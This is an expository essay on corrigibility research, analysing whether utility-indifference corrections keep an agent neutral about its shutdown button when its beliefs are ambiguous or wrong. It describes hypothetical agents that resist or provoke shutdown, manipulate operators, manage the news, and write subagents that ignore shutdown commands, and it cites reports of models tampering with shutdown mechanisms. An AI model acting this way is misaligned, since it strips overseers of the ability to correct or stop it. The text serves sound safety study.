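# Does shutdown indifference survive ambiguous or mistaken beliefs?

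## What is shutdown indifference, and how can beliefs be ambiguous or wrong?

An artificial agent has shutdown indifference if its expected utility stays the same when the chance that someone presses its shutdown button changes. Such an agent has no reason to guard the button or to push it. *Utility indifference* (Stuart Armstrong, 2010) proposed a way to produce this property, and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) adapted it to a simple model of an off-switch. Both methods add a correction to the agent's utility, and the size of the correction is calculated from expected values, which depend on the agent's beliefs. Both papers assume that the agent has one definite probability distribution. But an agent's beliefs can be wrong, or too vague to fit any single distribution, and it is unclear whether the correction still makes the agent indifferent in those cases.

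### The shutdown problem

Take an agent that runs a paperclip factory. A day of uninterrupted work is worth 10 to it, in whatever units its goal uses, and a day on which the operators shut it down at the start is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of a press at 30 percent, it expects 7. Disabling the button would raise that to 10, so the agent comes out ahead by disabling it at any cost below 3. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online encyclopedia entry, uses paperclips to make the same point: the resistance needs no separate goal of survival, only a forecast that a switched-off agent makes fewer paperclips. (Words like "wants" and "expects" are shorthand here. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, notes that a reader who objects to them can imagine an agent that acts as if it had wants.)

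The simple fixes work poorly. A designer could write a shutdown routine into the agent's code, but Arbital objects that an agent able to modify itself would have reason to delete the routine. A designer could also penalise tampering, but Soares and colleagues reply that the agent would still search for forms of tampering that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They would prefer an agent with no incentive to search for them.

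In Thornley's version of the problem, the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Soares and colleagues have a longer list, which also requires that any new agents the agent builds obey shutdown commands. The ban on causing a press matters because, as they point out, an agent that gains from shutdown but can't reach the button might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it.

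*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the half of the requirement that says an agent should not encourage its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps both halves and gives its model agent explicit actions for blocking and for causing shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also works from the 2015 list. If a designer can make an agent indifferent to shutdown, the agent meets both halves of the requirement.

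Soares and colleagues used the shutdown button as a simple model of correction in general, not as a device they planned to build. Later work does involve actual shutdown mechanisms. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns recorded agent runs into shutdown tests, cites work from the same year in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

### Expected utility and Armstrong's definition

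A utility function assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability the agent gives to each outcome. A conditional expectation is the same kind of average, taken only over outcomes in which some event happens, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one.

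Suppose an uninterrupted day at the factory is worth 12 if the machines run well and 8 if they run badly, with even odds, and the operators press the button one day in five regardless of how the machines are running. The agent then faces a 40 percent chance of 12, a 40 percent chance of 8 and a 20 percent chance of 0. Its expected utility is 8, and its conditional expectation given no press is 10. If the operators press the button more often, the expected utility falls but the conditional expectation stays at 10.

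Armstrong's motivating example is a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. An ordinary AI that meant to defect would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. An AI that valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection would most likely skip that step, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail. The direct way to arrange this is to set the utility of destruction equal to that of defection. But that requires knowing the utility of defection, and Armstrong remarks that anyone who knew it would want to set it to zero or minus infinity straight away.

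So he defined indifference as a relation between two events. Let S and T be events that cannot both happen, and let U(S) be the expected utility of S "if we were certain" that S was going to happen, which is to say the conditional expectation given S. A utility function is indifferent between S and T when

U(S) = U(T).

Moving probability from S to T, with their combined probability fixed, then does not change total expected utility. The factory agent as described fails the test because its two values, 0 and 10, differ. Armstrong's remedy shifts the utilities on one side by the difference between the two conditional expectations.

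Both sides of that equation are averages under the agent's own probability estimate. Two events that balance under one distribution may not balance under another, and the definition doesn't specify which distribution is right. Armstrong had a related concern when he advised tying the mechanism to something like a quantum measurement, partly because its probability stays constant, and warned against relying on "a probabilistic measure of ignorance". The probability that a human operator will press a button isn't constant in this way.

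### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues use a minimal model of the problem. The agent takes a first action, observes whether the programmers press the button, and then takes a second action, such as carrying on or shutting down. The agent's overall utility is built from two utility functions. The normal one is the programmers' first attempt at specifying their goals, which they do not fully trust, and the shutdown one rewards stopping. The overall utility equals the normal one if the programmers don't press the button, and the shutdown one plus a correction if they do.

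Five quantities describe the agent's situation, and all of them can vary with its first action.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Factory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | press probability | chance of a press | any value |
| n | continuation value | expected value of the normal goal, given no press | 10 |
| s | shutdown value | expected value of the shutdown goal, before correction, given a press | 0 |
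| f | correction term | amount added to utility after a press | 10 |
| g | neutrality gap | s + f − n | 0 |

The agent gains from a press if g is positive, loses from one if g is negative, and gains nothing by changing q if g is zero. The correction f is set to n − s, computed under a probability distribution called the reference belief. The agent then chooses its actions using whatever beliefs it has at the time. The 2015 model uses the same distribution for both, but the two can differ, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may not have a single distribution.

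### Ellsberg's urns

The standard demonstration that a sensible chooser can lack a single probability distribution comes from economics. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Daniel Ellsberg, 1961) asks readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Urn I has an unknown ratio of red to black, and Urn II has exactly 50 of each. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but for each colour they preferred to bet on Urn II.

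No probability fits those choices. Let p be the chance of red from Urn I. Preferring red from Urn II means that p is below one half. Preferring black from Urn II means that 1 − p is below one half, so p is above one half.

Ellsberg's other example uses only one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in an unknown mix. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) adds the range of winning chances for each bet, which makes the pattern easier to see.

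| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People often choose both I over II and IV over III. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more likely than red, since yellow appears on both sides. These implications contradict each other whatever the size of the prize.

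These choices violate Leonard Savage's axioms, which are rules of consistent choice that let an observer infer a person's probabilities. Ellsberg's evidence was informal, collected under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but Machina and Siniscalchi report that experimenters have since confirmed the typical preferences. A minority preferred the unknown mix, which violates the axioms equally. Several people, including Savage himself, kept to their choices after thinking through the conflict with the axioms.

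Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for a quality of the chooser's information about likelihoods that depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is and how well it agrees. Even plentiful information can be ambiguous if it conflicts. The chooser may also know some of the probabilities. In the one-urn case, the chance of red is exactly 1/3, and only the split of the remaining 2/3 is unknown. The distributions that remain possible make up the chooser's set of priors. Ellsberg's examples from outside the laboratory include the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. An agent's information about whether an operator will press a button seems similarly ambiguous when neither of them has met the situation before.

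An artificial agent need not share human habits. Its designers could have it obey Savage's axioms and settle on a single probability, as Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu did when Ellsberg gave them his urn problem. This would remove ambiguity from the agent's choices, but the agent would know no more about what is in the urn, and its probability could be wrong.

### Risk, ambiguity, error and misspecification

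The factory shows how these conditions differ. Keep the two kinds of day, worth 12 and 8.

Under risk, the agent has one fully specified distribution, which gives a good day a chance of one half, so n is 10. Under ambiguity, the agent can say only that the chance of a good day is between one quarter and three quarters, so n is between 9 and 11, and the agent has no basis for picking a point in that range. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) defines ambiguity this way, as uncertainty about which distribution in a set is correct, assuming the set contains the correct one.

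A precise but wrong belief looks like risk to the agent. The agent gives a good day a chance of one half and calculates an expected value of 10, while the true chance is three quarters and the true expected value is 11. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, note that "behavioral" models in economics and finance often describe such an agent, which maximises expected utility under probabilities that differ systematically from those that govern the data. If the agent reached its one half by averaging over several models, including the true one, more evidence could still correct its belief.

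Misspecification is worse in that respect. Suppose a machine fault, which appears in none of the agent's models, makes an uninterrupted day worth only 2. The agent's range, 9 to 11, now excludes the true value, and no amount of evidence can lead the agent to give weight to a model it doesn't consider. Misspecification overlaps with plain error, since an agent that considers only one model, and the wrong one, has both problems. It can also accompany ambiguity, since an agent may be unsure which of its models is right when none of them is.

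Researchers use "misspecification" both for the fact that the truth lies outside the set of models a decision maker considers and for the decision maker's worry that it might. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) build a decision rule around the worry. Their decision maker, say a policy maker with a handful of climate models, fears that none is correct and gives some weight to distributions outside the set. Hansen and Sargent use the terms slightly differently, with ambiguity as doubt about how to weight the models and misspecification as doubt about the models themselves. The difference between the fact and the worry matters for a shutdown button, because an agent can have the wrong models without worrying that they are wrong.

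An unclear instruction is a different problem from an unknown probability. If an operator shouts "stop the line" and the agent cannot tell whether that means one conveyor or the whole factory, the words are ambiguous, and the operator can clear this up by saying more. Ellsberg's chooser, by contrast, understands "draw a red ball" perfectly. Soares and colleagues discuss ambiguous wording when they ask what "shut down" should mean for an agent that has begun to put up a building. It could mean dropping the heavy machinery's controls at once, or first taking down what the agent has built. That question would remain even if the agent knew every probability.

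### Three meanings of "neutral"

Vague beliefs also give the word "neutral" three possible meanings. The first is indifference, which in Thornley's terms means that the agent ranks each of two options at least as high as the other. Any improvement to one option, however small, then makes the agent prefer it. The second is what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where the agent ranks neither option at least as high as the other. A small improvement to one option may then still leave the agent without a preference. The third is that the agent follows the worst-case rule, judging each option by its lowest expected utility over the set of priors, and the two lowest values are equal.

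Bets on red from Ellsberg's two urns show the difference between indifference, a preferential gap and a preference based on the worst case. Count each dollar as one unit of utility. An agent that gives red from Urn I a probability of one half is indifferent between the bets, and raising the Urn I prize from $100 to $101 makes it choose Urn I. An agent that ranks one bet above another only when every possible mix of balls supports the ranking has a preferential gap. It still prefers neither bet after the increase, because Urn I is the worse bet if it holds 20 red balls and the better one if it holds 80. An agent that follows the worst-case rule chooses Urn II, because it values the Urn I bet at 0 and the Urn II bet at 50.

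The same agent does treat red and black from Urn I as equal, because each has a worst case of 0. Yet one colour is the better bet in 100 of the 101 possible mixes.

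## Why does the correction work for an agent with precise beliefs, and what does it cost?

The correction makes a day with a press exactly as good as a day without one, whatever the agent's first action, so the agent has no reason to use any resources to influence the button. But the design has serious drawbacks even when the agent's beliefs are precise and true.

### Why a fixed reward fails

A simpler design would pay the agent a constant amount for shutting down after a press. Suppose the factory agent gets 6. Its expected utility is then

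(1 − q) × 10 + q × 6,

which falls as q rises. With an even chance of a press the agent expects 8. Now let it spend 1 unit of production on talking the operators out of pressing, which lowers n to 9 and q to 10 percent. It then expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7, so the talk pays for itself. A reward of 14 reverses the incentive. The agent expects 12 if it leaves the operators alone, and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.5 if it spends the same unit on provoking them, so that q rises to 90 percent.

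Soares and colleagues prove the general version. The agent will take any costly action that makes a press less likely if the reward is low enough, and any costly action that makes a press more likely if the reward is high enough. In the factory, neither kind of influence is worth its cost if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. That range shrinks as the cost falls. At a cost of 0.1 instead of 1, it runs from 9.775 to 10.025, and as the cost approaches zero, it narrows to 10.

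Fixing the reward at 10 works in a case simple enough to solve in advance, and Soares and colleagues use a fixed reward in their smallest example. Usually, though, the designer doesn't know the continuation value when building the agent, and the value changes as the agent works. If a large order raises the value of an uninterrupted day to 15, a reward of 10 is 5 too low and the agent tries to prevent shutdown. If a supplier goes bankrupt and the day is worth only 4, the same reward is 6 too high and the agent tries to get itself shut down.

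### Deriving neutrality

The correction term replaces the constant with a number that follows the agent's prospects. For each first action, the designer sets

f = n − s.

The n is a bonus that compensates the agent for the work it loses. Subtracting s takes away whatever the agent would have got from the shutdown goal. With the unpressed case worth n and the pressed case worth s + f, the expected utility of the action is

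(1 − q)n + q(s + f)
= (1 − q)n + q(s + n − s)
= n.

The press probability has dropped out. With the correction in place, the agent's options in the factory look like this.

| First action | q | n | s | f | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry on as usual | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| talk the operators out of pressing | 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| provoke the operators into pressing | 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

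The agent carries on as usual, and it would do so even if influencing the operators cost a thousandth of a unit.

The definition is only apparently circular. The value of s depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on its utility, which contains f. But Soares and colleagues point out that f depends only on the first action, so it adds the same amount to every second action and can't change which of them is best. After a press the agent ranks its options by the shutdown goal alone, so it shuts down. The designer can work out that behaviour first and calculate f from it. An agent that acts and observes many times needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

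*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the result with a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. The attendant promises to adjust the blue box to match the red one. The player's best strategy is to put all $100 in the red box, and the player then has no reason to care how the coin lands. But the player also has no reason to put anything in the blue box. Similarly, the agent has no reason to prepare for being shut down, and most of the design's drawbacks follow from this.

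### Four assumptions

Soares and colleagues don't list their assumptions in this form, but the algebra above needs four.

1. The correction and the choice rest on the same belief. The n and s inside f cancel the ones in the agent's own forecast only if they are the same numbers. If they differ, the expected utility is n + qg, and q matters again. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, assume that the agent knows the true model of its world. They add that if the agent's model differs from the truth, the calculations have to use the agent's model.

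2. Both conditional expectations exist. If the agent is certain that nobody will press, there are no outcomes with a press to average over, so s has no value and neither does f. An action that destroys the button for good creates exactly this problem, and it is an action that the correction ought to cover. Armstrong's note *Indifference utility functions* gives every press a small chance of not taking effect and calculates the bonus from those failures. That keeps the bonus defined when a press is certain, though it doesn't help when a press is impossible.

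3. The correction is one number per action. If f varied with what the agent did after a press, the agent would choose how to shut down with an eye to the size of the correction. Because f is an average, it also balances the two cases only on average, before the agent learns how the day is going.

4. Value is linear in probabilities. The value of the whole prospect is the weighted average of the values of its two cases, and adding f to every outcome in one case raises the value of that case by f. Expected utility has both properties. The worst-case rule lacks the averaging property. It values bets on red and on black from Ellsberg's unknown urn at 0 each, but a fair coin toss between them at 50.

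### Acting as if nobody will press

The agent's expected utility is n, the expected value of the normal goal given no press, so it chooses its first action exactly as an agent with only the normal goal would if that agent were sure nobody was going to press. Soares and colleagues prove this. They wanted the agent to pursue its normal goal until a press, and in one sense it does.

Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, imagines a paperclip-making agent that can place a sealed bet on its own shutdown. Nobody opens the bet for 364 days, so it can't affect whether the button is pressed. If the button isn't pressed, the agent wins one paperclip. If it is, a researcher destroys a million. When the chance of a press is 90 percent, the bet loses about 900,000 paperclips on average. The corrected agent still accepts, because the bet raises n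 by one paperclip and f compensates for the losses, which occur only if the button is pressed.

### Managing the news

The agent can also change which outcomes go with "no press". In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the normal goal if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can simply watch, or it can first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it watches, the absence of a press carries no information about the coin, and

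n = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads, and

n = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

So the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and tails still yields nothing for the normal goal, but the agent now shuts down when that happens and the correction credits it with 10. The agent would therefore give up anything less than 5 units of real value to have the arm.

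The neutrality gap is zero whether or not the agent builds the arm, so the derivation still holds. The correction makes the agent indifferent to how often a press happens, but not to which outcomes a press accompanies.

Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would be evidence of. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". The problem arises however unlikely the good outcome is. For example, a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of paying 1,000 is worth 1,000 to the agent if an arm presses the button whenever the ticket loses. An Arbital article describes the same flaw in a related design that always weights the unpressed case at 75 percent and the pressed case at 25 percent. If an agent with this design saw an asteroid heading for Earth, it would commit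 to pressing its button if the asteroid struck, because the unpressed case would then contain no strike.

The agent can also have an incentive to prevent a press. If a device is set to press the button on heads, the agent gains by removing it, since n is 0 with the device and 5 without. Soares and colleagues worry more about the human version, in which operators might tend to shut the agent down just when something happens that its flawed normal goal rates as excellent news. The agent would then gain by changing the operators. After any bad luck, it would also gain by deliberately causing harm to get the programmers to press the button. These are the same incentives to prevent and to cause a press that the design was supposed to remove.

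### Subagents that don't shut down

The expected utility of an action is n, so the shutdown value s has no influence on the first action. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for a factory's heavy machinery. Suppose that software which halts the machines on a shutdown command takes slightly longer to write, which lowers n to 9.99. Software without that feature leaves n at 10, but the machines keep running unattended after the shutdown button is pressed, an outcome that has a value of −1,000 under the shutdown goal.

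| Software | n | s | f | Value without a press | Value after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halts on command | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| ignores the command | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the command because the correction grows by enough to cover the damage. It would make the same choice however large the damage was and however small the saving. Arbital traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, since anything that lowers s raises f by the same amount. An agent that can modify itself will also not give up anything to keep its shutdown routine. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives the example of an agent that coordinates drones and will not accept any inconvenience to make sure that they land, rather than fall out of the sky, when it shuts down.

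Soares and colleagues expect this to be harder to fix than managing the news, because compensating the agent for lost shutdown value is central to the method. They also see a conflict in their requirements, since an agent that must behave exactly like a maximiser of its normal goal until somebody presses the button can't also use resources to stay ready for a press. Telling it to put preserving shutdown above everything else would be no better, because it might then pour resources into repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Somebody has to decide how much readiness is worth, but the correction cancels the term a designer would naturally use to express that.

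They report that Armstrong's own version avoids the subagent problem but still makes the agent behave as if it had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) presents the method as a general way to change an agent's values. The agent maximises one utility function before the change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Armstrong limits this to changes that the programmers have told the agent to accept, because the agent shouldn't accept changes made by a hijacker.

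### A conflict with sensible betting

Audere proves that a better formula can't, in general, keep the neutrality while avoiding the bad bets. The proof uses two conditions on an agent that should be neutral about some event and otherwise pursue a utility function U.

If two actions give the event the same probability, the sane pure bets condition requires the agent to prefer the one with the higher expected U. The weak indifference condition requires the agent to prefer one action to another if it has the higher expected U both when the event happens and when it doesn't. An agent that chose the other action would be giving up utility in both cases to get a probability it liked better.

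In the example, Northland and Southland are at war and exactly one will win. The agent should be neutral about which one wins, but it can profit by sending a courier to either country with a bet on the result. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits, because doing so is dangerous. He is also a persuasive pacifist, so whichever country he visits will probably surrender, which lowers its chance of winning to 10 percent.

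| Courier goes to | Bet on | Expected U if Northland wins | Expected U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The two conditions then force four preferences.

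1. If the courier goes to Northland, both bets leave the war's odds the same, and a bet on Southland is worth 0.8 against 0.1. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers to bet on Southland.
2. A bet on Southland does better by way of Southland than by way of Northland whoever wins, 0 against −0.1 and 1 against 0.9. By weak indifference, the agent prefers to send it to Southland.
3. If the courier goes to Southland, the odds are again the same for both bets, and a bet on Northland is worth 0.8 against 0.1. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers to bet on Northland.
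4. A bet on Northland does better by way of Northland whoever wins, 1 against 0.9 and 0 against −0.1. By weak indifference, the agent prefers to send it to Northland, which is where it started.

The preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences satisfies both conditions in every situation. Audere adds that the same kind of example exists for any utility function that assigns different values to at least two outcomes. All the probabilities in the example are exact and correct, so better information would not help.

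Treating a Southland victory as a press of the button shows which condition the 2015 design gives up. The corrected agent considers only the column for a Northland victory, so it sends the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland. That choice scores 1.0 in the column, but its true expected value is 0.1. The agent satisfies weak indifference but bets badly. An ordinary maximiser of U bets well, but when betting on Southland it prefers to send the courier to Northland, even though sending the same bet to Southland pays more whoever wins. It accepts the lower payoff because the courier's visit to Northland makes its bet more likely to win.

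A commenter on Audere's post disputes that an agent should satisfy sane pure bets. Suppose an agent that aims to raise human intelligence can either run careful studies or release a virus that raises intelligence sooner but also rewrites people's values so that they never want to shut the agent down. If the chance of a press is near zero either way, sane pure bets requires the agent to release the virus. The objection seems right, because equal press probabilities don't show that the agent hasn't interfered with its operators. It doesn't affect the proof, but it bears on which condition a designer should be willing to drop. Audere would like a design that breaks one or both conditions in limited ways, so that the resulting behaviour stays safe or the losses stay within known bounds.

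### Events the agent cannot influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke treat acting as if something will not happen as a useful tool, which they call effective disbelief. The agent's beliefs stay accurate. Its reward is a constant c if some event Z happens and its ordinary reward R if Z doesn't, so it expects

P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × E(R given no Z).

If nothing the agent does can change P(Z), the c term is a constant, so the agent maximises the total by maximising expected R given no Z, as an agent that thought Z impossible would. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if, at every point in the agent's history, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. An operator's decision to press a button is rarely unriggable. If the agent can influence the decision, c is a fixed shutdown reward, and the agent has the same incentives as the factory agent that got 6 or 14. The coin-and-arm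 trick also depends on the agent being able to rig the button.

Much of their paper is about replacing an event that the agent can influence with one that it can't. Their example is a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at the door of a concert hall and later serves drinks. It earns 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one. It also loses 1 if it asks for identification or if human staff catch it in a mistake. The staff recheck one guest in a hundred. Half the guests are adults, and appearance correctly indicates whether a guest is an adult two times in three. The robot expects about 0.5 per guest if it gives wristbands only to guests who look adult. It expects 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it does.

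One remedy makes the drinks reward depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. That depends only on the guest's age, which the robot can't change, so the robot goes back to judging guests honestly. The method requires a sensible default policy, and it takes actual control away from the humans. With a shutdown button, the agent would respond to whether the operators would have pressed it under the default policy, not to whether they actually press it.

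The other remedy, the causal counterfactual, uses stand-in events so that the actual event still determines the reward. The robot earns or loses its drinks reward only for guests whose identification the human staff actually checked, depending on whether it was valid. The robot can't influence those checks and usually can't tell which guests had one, so it treats every wristband as informative. This remedy requires stand-ins that are unriggable, at least one of which must remain possible after every history, and each must be statistically independent of the reward attached to it.

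Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe corrective rewards, which serve the same purpose as f when an agent switches from one reward to another. They found that these corrections are unstable. Deleting the correction would not change the agent's expected reward, so the agent has no reason to keep it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which would give the agent a small incentive to keep the correction.

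### The causal version and Taylor's objections

Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) describes how the causal approach applies to the button, using a hidden three-sided die. With a tiny probability the die triggers a mechanism that jams the button, and with the same tiny probability it triggers one that pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees whether the button goes down but never sees the die. Its utility counts only the two rare cases, with normal utility weighted by w where the button jams and shutdown utility weighted by 1 − w where the mechanism pushes it. Physical force on the button makes no difference in either case, so the agent has no reason to apply it or prevent it.

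This removes two of the problems described above. The calculations follow from Taylor's formula, though Taylor doesn't work through these examples. In the coin case, an arm pushing at a jammed button achieves nothing, so the coin is worth 5 with or without the arm. In the machinery case, the damage from unstoppable machines now counts. If w is one half, software that halts on command scores 0.5 × 9.99 + 0.5 × 0, or about 5, while software that ignores the command scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000, or −495.

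Taylor raises two objections. First, the agent ignores nearly all of the real probability, since the die almost always does nothing. Second, in the cases the agent does count, whether the button goes down is unrelated to whether anybody is pushing it, and the agent will bet on that basis. It might bet that a button an operator is pressing will stay up, which almost never happens in reality.

The other problem looks worse. When the button jams, operators who were trying to press it will notice that the agent is still running and try something else, such as bombs, in Taylor's example. That would reduce the agent's normal utility in exactly the cases it counts, so the agent gains by making sure in advance that the operators won't resist, perhaps by manipulating them. Taylor thinks that telling people to do nothing if the button fails seems brittle and unrealistic. In his survey *All the indifference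 designs*, Armstrong accepts that his own original idea has this problem. It compares people who press the button with people who try to press it and fail, when the useful comparison is with people who choose not to press, and those two groups may behave very differently afterwards. The design he prefers there shifts the weights on the two rewards back to a default after each action. It needs a default probability of a press, which is another estimate that somebody has to get right.

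### Carey and Everitt's conditions

Despite these gaps, Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give sufficient conditions for indifference to produce an agent that people can control. Their target, shutdown instructability, has three parts. The agent must be obedient, meaning that it and any subagents shut down whenever the human asks. It must ensure vigilance, meaning that the human asks whenever, on the information they have, shutdown would be better for them than letting the agent continue. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down doesn't leave the human with negative expected utility. Caution rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

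They prove that the 2015 correction, paired with a shutdown goal that heavily penalises failure to shut down, meets a weaker version of this target under four conditions. In the weaker version, the agent obeys the requests that actually arise but needn't be ready to obey others.

1. Any first action that is best for the normal goal, given no shutdown request, leaves the human vigilant.
2. After any such first action, the agent can still obey a request to shut down.
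3. Whatever policy the agent follows, a request to shut down and a request to continue both have a probability above zero.
4. Whatever policy the agent follows, shutting it down doesn't leave the human with negative expected utility.

These are strong conditions. Requiring that the human stays vigilant assumes that the agent's normal goal never rewards misleading them, and requiring that the agent can still obey assumes that the subagent problem doesn't arise. Carey and Everitt call the requirement of non-zero probabilities "full support", and it guarantees that both conditional expectations in f exist. Full support concerns the agent's beliefs as well as its abilities, so an agent that rules out a shutdown request fails it even if the request is possible.

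The causal version, which Carey and Everitt call causal indifference, needs weaker assumptions. It evaluates each policy as if an outside intervention had set the request, so it doesn't matter how likely the agent thinks the request is, and full support is unnecessary. It also requires only that some obedient policy exists, because the agent now has a reason to choose it. The agent then meets the full target and would obey even a request it never expected. The proof still assumes that the best policy is cautious and keeps the human vigilant.

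Carey and Everitt give an example where that assumption fails for both designs. An operator is equally likely to want a shutdown or not. Without manipulation, the operator asks for exactly what they want, but a manipulated operator may fail to ask for a shutdown they want. The agent's normal reward is higher if it manipulates the operator. Under either design, the agent manipulates the operator for that extra reward, changing the instruction as a side effect, and then follows the instruction faithfully. The operator's average utility is −1/4, worse than if the agent had shut down.

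## What happens when the agent's beliefs are precise but wrong?

An agent with badly wrong beliefs can still be exactly neutral about whether its shutdown button is pressed, as long as the correction is calculated from the same wrong beliefs. If the correction is based on different beliefs, the agent will prefer one outcome, pressed or not pressed, and will accept losses elsewhere to get it.

### The size of the gap

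Write r for the reference belief, which sets the correction, and p for the belief the agent acts on. The correction is f = n_r − s_r, and the agent expects

(1 − q)n_p + q(s_p + n_r − s_r)
= n_p + qg,

where

g = (n_r − n_p) − (s_r − s_p).

Here q also comes from p, since the agent uses its own estimate of the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues model only one belief, but the formula follows by substitution into their definition of f. The gap is the difference between the continuation values under the two beliefs, minus the difference between the shutdown values.

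| Reference belief (n, s) | Agent's belief (n, s) | f | g | Agent's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10 | 0 | none |
| 10, 0 | 16, 0 | 10 | −6 | prevent a press |
| 10, 0 | 4, 0 | 10 | 6 | cause a press |
| 10, 0 | 13, 3 | 10 | 0 | none |
| 16, 0 | 16, 0 | 16 | 0 | none |

If an agent rates both cases 3 units higher than the reference belief implies, it is still neutral because the disagreements cancel. Only a disagreement about the difference between the cases would make it favor one.

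The true values don't appear in the formula. Suppose an uninterrupted day is really worth 10, but the agent thinks it is worth 16. The agent will resist shutdown if the correction is 10, the true value, and will be neutral if it is 16, the agent's own mistaken estimate. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke advise calculating everything in the agent's own model. Designers who know better than the agent should either keep their knowledge out of the correction or give it to the agent as well.

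The gap also gives the agent a reason to influence whether the operators press the button. With g at −6, an action that lowers q from 50 to 10 percent raises the agent's expected value by 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, before subtracting any lost production. Suppose the action is the talk with the operators, which uses up 1 unit of production, and the correction accounts for that loss. The agent expects 16 − 0.5 × 6 = 13 if it leaves the operators alone and 15 − 0.1 × 6 = 14.4 if it talks them out of pressing. An agent that values the day at 4 has the opposite incentive. It expects 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 if it leaves them alone and 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4 if it provokes them into pressing.

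### When the correction shares the mistake

If r and p are the same, g is zero for every action and the agent picks the action with the highest n_p. That action may still disable the button. Suppose the factory agent can save 0.1 units by cutting an electrical circuit. It believes that the circuit feeds a few spare lamps, but the circuit also carries the signal from the shutdown button. The agent cuts the circuit, which disables the button even though the agent has no interest in doing so. *Corrigibility Transformation* acknowledges the same weakness in its own design, where an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and points to work on making agents more conservative.

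Correcting the agent's belief about the circuit wouldn't help much. Even if the agent knew that the cut would lower the chance of a press getting through from 50 percent to 1 percent, it would still make the cut, because a neutral agent values 0.1 units more than any change in q.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a small error of this kind can do. In Carey's games, an agent uses a human's instructions to try to learn what the human wants, but one time in ten its reward function has a reversed sign, a programming mistake that the agent doesn't know about. In 5 percent of games, the reversed sign makes an action that loses 50 look like a gain of 54. Averaged over all games, these losses come to 2.5 per game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human can't come out ahead on average unless something stops the faulty agent.

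| Design | What the faulty agent does | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| agent decides for itself whether to obey a shutdown instruction | ignores it | negative |
| hard-coded to obey, no way round the button | shuts down | at least 0.9 |
| hard-coded to obey, can go round the button | goes round it | negative |
| same, with a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, as does an agent without the fault | 0 |
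| same, with a compensatory reward, and going round has a tiny cost | shuts down | positive |
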